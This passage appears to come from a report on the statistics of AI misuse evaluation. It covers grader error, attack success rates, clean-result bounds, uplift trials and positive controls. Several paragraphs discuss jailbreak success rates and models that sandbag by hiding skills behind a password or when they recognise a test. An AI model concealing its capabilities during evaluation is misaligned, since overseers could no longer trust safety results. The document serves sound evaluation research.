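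Agreement can also be very poor. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study unrelated to misuse, two experts rated the overall quality of AI-written analyses. Their agreement on the same kind of measure was −0.15, and their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI system being compared. Negative values can occur when the items are few and similar in quality, because small disagreements between graders then have a large effect on the measure. Red-team graders may face the same difficulty with borderline answers, which often decide the verdict.

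Gupta and colleagues had at least two scientists and two security specialists grade each plan, and added another expert if two scores differed by 3 or more points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on an estimate of likelihood. This limits the influence of one unusually strict or lenient grader, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

### Error rates of automated graders

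A large red-team campaign can produce more text than experts have time to read. Amazon, for example, reports more than 9,700 adversarial prompts for its Nova models. Many evaluators therefore use a language model as the grader, and its grades can differ greatly from those of human experts.

The automated grader in *FUSE*, GPT-4o-mini, gave much higher scores than the experts on both scales. It overestimated how well models resisted attacks by 23.8 points on average, which would cause a screen to miss risky models, and how usable the harmful content was by 18.4 points, which would cause it to flag safe ones. Even on the eight conversations that the grader called unsafe, its resistance scores were 40 points too high. It ranked items in roughly the same order as the experts, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, so its scores are more useful for ranking answers than for deciding whether a model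 passes a fixed threshold.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels. On a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful according to the human labels, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. Moving the pass mark did not fix this. A grader that guessed would score a random harmful output above a random harmless one with probability 0.5. For one grader, on outputs from one model, that probability ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on how testers had obtained the outputs.

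This was a hard test, because the researchers labelled only outputs that another automated grader had already flagged. Those outputs included few obvious refusals, which are easy to grade correctly, so accuracy over a whole campaign would be higher. The researchers could not measure how much harmful output the earlier grader missed, but its flags were unreliable. By the paper's counts, people judged 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged outputs, or 78 per cent, to be harmless. The graders being tested were also older models, and a leading model of late 2026 might do better.

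Automated graders sometimes give more weight to politeness, formatting and apparent completeness than to accuracy or safety, according to research cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In one experiment, adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98 per cent. Using several graders does not necessarily help, because on some kinds of request all four graders tested agreed almost every time and were still usually wrong.

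If evaluators know how often a grader errs, they can correct the success rate it reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity and specificity here describe how accurately the grader classifies single answers, not how accurately a campaign classifies models. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 marks 34 per cent of attempts as successful, the corrected success rate is (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 20 per cent.

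The correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor, because its denominator is then close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the denominator can also differ greatly between the models being graded. Mistral Large graded answers to biology exam questions, a task unrelated to misuse. The denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the numerator becomes an error of about 11 points in the result. When Fiedler applied error rates measured on one model to both, the corrected biology comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A developer therefore needs human labels for the model it is testing, even if the same grader performed well on an earlier one.

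### Comparing success rates between campaigns

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of their harmful requests that the model fulfilled. Developers may use these rates to argue that a new model is safer than an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are often invalid. For a comparison to be valid, the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each red team must measure its quantity accurately.

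In one published comparison, two jailbreak methods had success rates of 89 and 31 per cent against the same model. The method with the higher rate had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and its inventors counted the request as a success if the most promising response passed. The other method had only one response per request. The arithmetic on repeated attempts shows that this difference alone could produce a very large gap. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

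Even campaigns with identical rules can give misleading results if the grader makes different mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each comply with half of all requests, and the grader is right 80 per cent of the time on both, yet it reports success rates of 60 per cent for the first and 46 per cent for the second. These rates imply that the grader catches 90 per cent of real successes on the first system and counts 30 per cent of failures as successes, compared with 76 and 16 per cent on the second. Similarly, two automated graders often mistook Claude 2.1's safe answers for harmful ones, an error they rarely made with other models.

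A fall in the red-team success rate from 40 to 20 per cent is weak evidence that a new model is safer, unless the testers used comparable requests and numbers of attempts and someone checked the grader on both models. A fixed pass mark has the same problem, because a developer that flags any model above 30 per cent in effect applies a different standard whenever it changes the team, the deadline or the grader.

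Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. One confirmed case of serious help can justify flagging a model, whatever the success rate. This is one reason to treat the whole campaign as the unit of evidence. A competent grader must still assess the case, and the help must be compared with what an attacker could find elsewhere.

### Whether closed red teams are more accurate

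*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* claims that closed red teams "achieve a higher level of accuracy by incorporating sensitive details". It therefore recommends running a benchmark first and then red-teaming the models that score highly.

Such an advantage is plausible because a closed team can ask about material too hazardous to publish, such as the part of virology that SecureBio left out of the VCT, and so find capabilities that an open benchmark would miss. Experts who know the sensitive details can also recognise an answer that sounds right but would not work. Access to this material could therefore improve both sensitivity and specificity, but it would not correct errors caused by a short deadline, a silent filter or the lack of a comparison with internet search.

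The report gives no measurements to support the claim. Testing it would require a closed team and a benchmark to assess the same models, and an independent way to know which were hazardous. Higher overall accuracy would not be enough to confirm the claim. The illustrative red team classifies 92.5 of 100 models correctly on average, against 63 for the benchmark, but it clears three hazardous models while the benchmark clears one.

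Secrecy also makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that many red-team campaigns are private and that developers publish only brief summaries, with too little detail for anyone to repeat the work.

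## How much a clean result proves

A developer may send a model hundreds of harmful requests and get no harmful answers. This clean result should lower the odds that the model is hazardous by an amount that depends on how many requests the developer tried and how often a hazardous model would have given a harmful answer. Kaur (2026) works out the relationship in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from July 2026. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Kaur says that the paper's mathematics is elementary and rests on a result from 1983. A reader can check most of it with a calculator, so the main doubts are about how well the paper's assumptions fit real misuse tests.

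### The rule of three

If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of some kind of request, and testers send it n such requests as independent trials, the probability that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)^n.

To turn a clean result into an upper bound on p, testers find the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, that rate is about 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives 0.58 per cent. The two-sided formula in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly higher bound of 0.71 per cent.

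Drug regulators call for the rule of three when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Under this rule, if none of 1,500 patients had the side effect, its true rate is probably below 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, since a side effect that nobody checked for will not appear in the results.

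The bound leaves room for considerable risk. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000 would produce a clean result on 520 prompts 59 per cent of the time. Real failure rates can be nearly that low. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78 per cent of requests that broke the rules. A model with that failure rate would produce a clean result on 520 prompts about a third of the time.

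### From a clean result to new odds

To work out how much a clean result should change the odds, testers have to compare how likely it is from each kind of model. Let q1 be the chance that one trial elicits harm from a hazardous model, and q0 the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A clean result on n independent trials has probability (1 − q1)^n if the model is hazardous and (1 − q0)^n if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio is therefore

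[(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]^n.

For a single trial, q1 is the test's sensitivity and 1 − q0 is its specificity, so this is the same formula as for any test that clears a model.

Kaur usually sets q0 at half of q1, because a 50 per cent reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. If q1 is 1 in 1,000, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. With the illustrative prior odds of 1 to 9, this result lowers the chance that the model is hazardous from 10 per cent to 7.9 per cent. If q1 is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.073 and the chance falls to 0.8 per cent.

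Kaur also calculates how many prompts a clean result must cover to meet various standards:

| What the clean result should achieve | q1 = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time for a hazardous model | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
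| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row a developer needs depends on its prior odds and on how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm. In every row, a harm ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. Kaur's choice of q0 matters much less. Even if an acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, halving the odds would still take 69 prompts at 1 in 100 and 6,932 at 1 in 10,000.

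Kaur defines a result's evidential ceiling as the most that this single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if q1 is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any category of weapons-related harm is this rare, since the rates are largely unmeasured. If a developer suspects that one is, Kaur recommends that the developer say openly that clean results cannot settle the matter and rely on other evidence.

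These rates also depend on the grader. A stricter grader that counts borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate, which could make a rare category frequent enough for a feasible test to detect. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates of attack success varied by up to 33 per cent in either direction depending on the grader. But a stricter grader also changes what the test counts, and borderline answers may be of little use to an attacker.

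In defending benchmarks, Kaur compares a clean result on 520 prompts with a single harmful answer among the 520. If a hazardous model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100, the clean result is 1.4 times as strong as the single harmful answer. At that rate, however, both results are evidence that the model is acceptable, so the comparison favours benchmarks less than it appears to. A hazardous model would have given about five harmful answers and an acceptable one between two and three, so even a single harmful answer is fewer than expected. At 1 in 1,000, a single harmful answer counts against the model and is stronger evidence than a clean result. If the question is whether the model can give serious help at all, one confirmed and reproduced case is strong evidence whatever that rate is, as Kaur agrees.

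### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites, including AdvBench, HarmBench (400 prompts) and StrongREJECT (313). Kaur used the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the same harm rates for all of them, without running any models. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5 per cent. At 1 in 1,000, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite has only 2,100.

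Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate for one model. A developer would need to test each model on about 3,700 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. A comparison using AdvBench would detect that fall only 23 per cent of the time.

The audit provides little evidence about whether these suites contain the right questions. Most of them test for harmful responses, but XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur acknowledges these differences and included both suites because developers cite them to support the same kind of safety claim.

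Kaur compared two of the suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. The prompts in the two suites were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to those messages. This is limited evidence about misuse, because the messages came mostly from ordinary use, and an attacker's requests might look much more like the benchmark prompts. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

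### Estimating rare harms from fewer prompts

Counting harmful answers wastes some of the information in a test. A request that gets a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five small open-weight models. Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 17.9 per cent drew at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 1.6 to 74 per cent.

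Because so much repetition takes a lot of computation, Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason step by step before answering.

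They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 1 in 5,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 45 per cent chance when the request was reworded. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for another.

Forecasting can estimate the risk from requests that were not in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, estimated how likely each request was to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value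 86 per cent of the time. The method assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, so it could underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from failures and finds a new approach.

Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful ways an answer could continue and add up their probabilities. The true probability of a harmful answer is at least this total, provided the grader is right. Their method can show that a model with a clean result would sometimes give a harmful answer, but it cannot show that a model is safe.

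All of this weakens the practical advice to give up on benchmarks for very rare harms, at least for developers with full access to the model. It doesn't contradict Kaur's mathematics, which applies to counts of harmful answers in independent trials.

### One campaign, one trial

The same formula works for red-team campaigns if each campaign counts as one trial. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90 per cent of hazardous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or one-ninth. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the model is hazardous. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need a clean result on about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

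| Test with a clean result | q1 | q0 | Trials | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Campaign that separates the models well | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| Campaigns that separate them poorly | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 |
| Illustrative red team | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.66 |

Five failures by a team that succeeds against almost every model provide slightly less evidence than one failure by a team that rarely succeeds against acceptable models. Kaur writes in the caption that the two differ by two orders of magnitude, but the figures beneath it do not support this, and the difference per campaign is about fivefold. If q1 and q0 were equal, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. Kaur's formula therefore shows that a high attack success rate is not enough to make a red team's failures informative.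 Chouldechova and colleagues also doubted attack success rates as a basis for comparing models.

An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, has run one trial. All hundred prompts may fail because the expert started from one mistaken idea, and counting them separately would turn that mistake into a hundred independent failures to find harm.

Repeated attacks can succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of ten would have succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, and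 at least one of a hundred about 99 per cent. The hundred attempts succeeded only as often as about 21 independent ones would have. One possible reason is that some targets were much harder than others, so further attempts on the hard ones added little.

To get a second independent trial, a developer has to repeat the campaign with different testers who know nothing of the first attempt. Even this may add less than the formula implies, because the formula uses the same q1 for every hazardous model. Suppose the illustrative red team has a 70 per cent chance of catching each hazardous model in each campaign. Two failed campaigns would then cut the odds that a model is hazardous about tenfold. But if every campaign misses the same three of the ten hazardous models and wrongly flags the same harmless ones, a second failed campaign provides no further evidence.

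### When prompts resemble one another

Benchmark prompts can also fail to be independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group.

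If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect would be 3.4 and the prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 0.57 per cent to nearly 2 per cent. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result would only about halve the odds, instead of cutting them almost fourteenfold. These figures are rough, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly instead of putting the reduced prompt count into the formula.

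The size of the effect varies widely, so developers have to measure it. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, 2,400 answers to 120 prompts carried about as much information as 407 independent answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no effect in a large set of human preferences between models, where prompts were rarely reused. The effect can also differ between estimates made from the same data. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes 1,000 rows of data that carried as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating the median, but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A correlation measured on average harmfulness scores may therefore be wrong for the rare answers that give serious help.

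Developers seldom publish enough detail for readers to make the correction. Kaur reviewed nine reports on leading models and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience than the share of prompts.

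### A clean result on a capability benchmark

Capability benchmarks seldom produce zero successes, because even a model that guesses gets some questions right. A clean result on a benchmark therefore has to mean a score below a threshold that the developer chose in advance as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* calls some of its biological tests "rule-out evaluations". By this standard, the Claude Opus 4 results that Ho and Berg reviewed were not clean, because Anthropic could not rule out the danger.

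In a test of this kind, the whole benchmark is one trial. If the illustrative benchmark clears a model, the likelihood ratio is one-sixth, or about 2.6 bits. Adding questions only makes the score more precise and does not multiply the ratio as adding independent trials would. A score of 20 per cent on 322 questions has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, and four times as many questions would halve it. But the developer would still not know whether a model that scores exactly 20 per cent could give an attacker serious help.

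Kaur's approach fits pass-or-fail tasks better. If a model fails all ten sequences in either of Reflection AI's DNA tasks, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would succeed on up to 26 per cent of similar sequences. (The rule of three would give 30 per cent, but it is too rough for so few trials.) The test would still usually detect a model that succeeds 27.9 per cent of the time, Beam's average on the screening task, because such a model would fail all ten sequences only about 4 per cent of the time.

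The very low rates in Kaur's tables apply mainly to safeguard evaluations, where a model may be able to help but almost always refuses. A model that can do a dangerous task and doesn't refuse will often do it when prompted well, so a few dozen good trials may be enough to reveal the capability. The greater risk is that the trials leave out the task the attacker needs help with.

### Where q1 and q0 come from

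Kaur invented the campaign rates of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10 to show how the formula behaves. To estimate q1 for a real campaign, a developer would run the campaign against a positive control. Kaur says developers often build these controls but almost never report the results. Estimating q0 is harder because the developer needs models it knows are acceptable, and must measure how often testers wrongly report serious help from them.

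CSET's *How to improve AI red teaming* concludes that red-teaming as currently performed cannot provide quantifiable results about a model's risks. This is fair while q1 and q0 remain unknown, but a developer with good estimates of both could calculate how much evidence a failed campaign provides. Rough estimates would help too. If q1 is 0.90 and the developer can show only that q0 is at most 0.50, a failed campaign still provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence.

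Errors in q1 can do more damage. In Kaur's example of the campaign that separates the models well, the evidence from a failure falls from 3.17 to 2.17 bits if q1 is really 0.80 instead of 0.90. A positive control could also overestimate q1 if the model being screened recognises the test and hides its ability. If it did so half the time, q1 would fall to 0.45, and a failed campaign would provide only 0.7 bits. The developer would believe the result had cut the odds ninefold, but it would have cut them by less than 40 per cent.

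## Estimating error rates when the truth is unknown

Researchers normally measure a test's sensitivity and specificity by running it on cases whose true status they already know. A laboratory checking a new blood test uses samples from people who certainly have the disease and people who certainly do not. Evaluators of AI misuse tests have no such collection. There are few leading models, nobody appears to have published an agreed list of hazardous ones, and evaluators cannot wait for real attacks to reveal which models are hazardous. An attack could reveal that a model gives serious help, but a model that nobody has misused is not necessarily harmless, because it may not yet have attracted a capable attacker.

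### How many known cases a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its benchmark has a sensitivity of at least 0.90. If the true sensitivity were 0.90, the benchmark would catch n hazardous models in a row with probability 0.90^n. At n = 29 this probability is 4.7 per cent, the first value below 5 per cent. The developer therefore needs 29 models that it knows to be hazardous, and the benchmark must catch all of them. If the benchmark misses one, the developer needs 46 hazardous models in total. To show that a red team's specificity is at least 0.95, the developer needs 59 harmless models, and the red team must flag none of them.

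The illustrative population has only 10 hazardous models. If the benchmark catches 9 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 56 to almost 100 per cent. If the red team catches 7, the interval runs from 35 to 93 per cent. Even a regulator who knew which models were hazardous could not be confident about which test was more sensitive. Real models would provide less information than these intervals assume, because successive versions from one developer are similar and a test may err on all of them for the same reason.

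### Uplift trials as a reference standard

Evaluators judge other tests against a reference standard, which is the best available determination of whether a model is hazardous. Uplift trials are the obvious candidate because they measure how much a model helps a person. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* expresses the result as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means no help. It also recommends having the model do the task alone, to show how much the people contributed.

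Early trials mostly tested planning on paper. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild, statistically non-significant advantage over the internet alone. Such trials don't show whether better instructions help someone who has to carry them out by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question with a laboratory experiment. In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over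 eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed the sequence. The models may have helped with cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. People with the models also got further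 through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. Given their statistical assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that it is above 1.

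### Why the result does not settle the question

Whether these models were hazardous depends partly on the threshold for serious help. If the threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success on a task, the interval includes values above and below it. If it is a fivefold increase, an example that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* uses, the whole interval lies below it, and the trial is good evidence that these models did not reach it for these participants and tasks. But a fivefold threshold may be too lenient, since a smaller uplift could still matter a good deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

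The trial also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to complete the core sequence. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of completion. A finding of "no significant difference" was therefore likely even if the models gave that much help.

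*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a stricter procedure for researchers who want to claim safety. They choose in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them, then test whether the true effect is below it. The paper also recommends that the test have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

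The trial's other limits could lead it to overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, so a real novice would face further obstacles. But many participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

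A later analysis also complicates the explanation that novices failed because they lacked manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and chats. One task required people to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many had also ordered wrong fragments. In their last attempt, only 29 used both the right fragments and a suitable assembly method. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56.

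The higher figure may overstate the novices' manual skill, since people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial is weak evidence about newer models, which are the ones a developer has to screen. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials.

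### Trials that disagree

A trial using computer-based tasks gave a much larger estimate. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so a more skilful user could probably have got more help from them.

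The lower end of this interval, 2.63, is just above the upper end of the laboratory interval. The two ratios do not contradict each other, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success at physical tasks. But if the threshold for serious help were a threefold improvement, the models would count as hazardous by the computer trial's best estimate and harmless by the laboratory trial. Whether a benchmark was right to flag them would then depend on which trial was used as the standard. For harm whose final step is laboratory work, the laboratory trial is closer to the act that matters, though computer tasks may represent the parts that a novice could hand over to a model.

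The trial by Gupta and colleagues, published in July 2026, is newer, but it tested written plans rather than laboratory work. It found no material help in some areas, such as biology, but this does not show that there was none.

### Errors in the reference standard

When evaluators treat a trial's verdicts as the truth, its mistakes distort the error rates of every test they judge against it. Suppose that a hazardous model is one that doubles a novice's odds of completing the core sequence and that harmless models give no help at all. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would detect 36 per cent of the hazardous models and could wrongly report an effect for 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If a regulator ran such a trial on each of the 100 illustrative models, it would classify about 8 as hazardous, more than half of them wrongly. The benchmark and the red team would then appear to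 perform as follows, assuming that their errors had no connection with the trial's:

| Illustrative test | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Red-team campaign | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The red team appears to miss two in three hazardous models but actually misses fewer than one in three. Most of its apparent misses are harmless models that the trial misclassified as hazardous and the red team correctly cleared.

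Larger trials would help, but they are slow. In an account for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's designers says that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. The designer recommends running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model between trials. The proposal covers only models whose safeguards the developer can tighten after release, which excludes open-weight models.

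*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests doing that check statistically, with an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit the equation to past trials and run new ones only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying. This could eventually make a benchmark score much easier to interpret. For now there are too few comparable trials to fit such an equation reliably.

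### Positive controls

A developer that has no models known to be hazardous can make positive controls by training models in a specific skill, which need not be dangerous. For example, it could invent a fictional organism with its own laboratory procedure, write a training set about it, and train some copies of a model until they can solve problems with the procedure. It would then mix these with untrained copies and ask a red team to identify the copies that have the skill. The share of trained copies that the team identifies is an estimate of its sensitivity, and the share of untrained copies that it clears is an estimate of its specificity.

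The developer can also train a model to hide the skill, for instance by answering badly unless the prompt contains a password. This imitates sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Because the developer can unlock the skill with the password, it knows what the testers should have found. It can score the model with the password, without it, and after the testers have tried better prompts or further training. Comparing these scores shows how much of a hidden ability the testers' methods can recover. Developers can check a benchmark in the same way by writing questions about the invented procedure.

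If a red team finds the hidden skill in 14 of 20 copies of a model trained to conceal it, the team's estimated sensitivity is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 46 to 88 per cent. The developer could cheaply make more copies to narrow the interval. But if all the copies come from one model and hide the same skill in the same way, the results would mainly show how well the team detects that kind of concealment.

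Positive controls measure only how well testers can bring out a skill that a model has. They cannot show that the skill would help a real attacker or that the developer has set the threshold in the right place. A planted skill may also be easier to find than one the model acquired in ordinary training. Failure on a control is therefore usually more informative than success, because missing a simple planted skill reveals a problem with the team's testing, but a team that finds it could still miss a real danger.

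Amazon may already have a more realistic control. Gupta and colleagues report that after their trial showed material help with radiological plans, Amazon added training data to counter it and updated its content filters. When the trial was repeated, the changed model scored below every threshold. A red team could test both versions without knowing which was which. The original would serve as a positive control for radiological planning, but only if the experts who rated the plans were right. The changed version would be a useful comparison for testing safeguards but not capability, because the knowledge may still be in the model behind the refusals and filters.

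### Inferring error rates from agreement

Latent-class estimation can be used without any models whose true status is known. It treats each model's status as a hidden, or latent, variable and estimates the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree. Medical researchers use it for diseases that no test identifies perfectly.

If the illustrative tests err independently among models of the same true status, their average results for the 100 models are:

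| | Red team flags | Red team clears |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark flags | 8.1 | 36.9 |
| Benchmark clears | 3.4 | 51.6 |

An analyst who sees only this table has to estimate five unknowns: the proportion of hazardous models and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The table has four cells, but they must add up to 100, so only three of them can vary freely. Three numbers cannot determine five unknowns, and very different explanations fit equally well:

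| Number hazardous | Benchmark sensitivity | Benchmark specificity | Red-team sensitivity | Red-team specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

Both rows produce the same pattern of agreement to one decimal place. The second row has three times as many hazardous models as the first, and the red team misses nearly two-thirds of them. Testing more models would measure the agreement more precisely, but it would not show which row is right.

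The Hui-Walter design adds a second population with a different proportion of hazardous models. This gives three more free frequencies but only one more unknown, the new proportion, so there are now six of each. Suppose the second population has 100 models, 50 of them hazardous. With the original error rates, the red team would flag 37.5 of them on average. With the rates in the second row, it would flag at most 36 on average, even if every model were hazardous, so those rates no longer fit. But chance could easily account for a difference of 1.5 models in 100, so telling the two sets of rates apart would take more models, even though there are enough equations.

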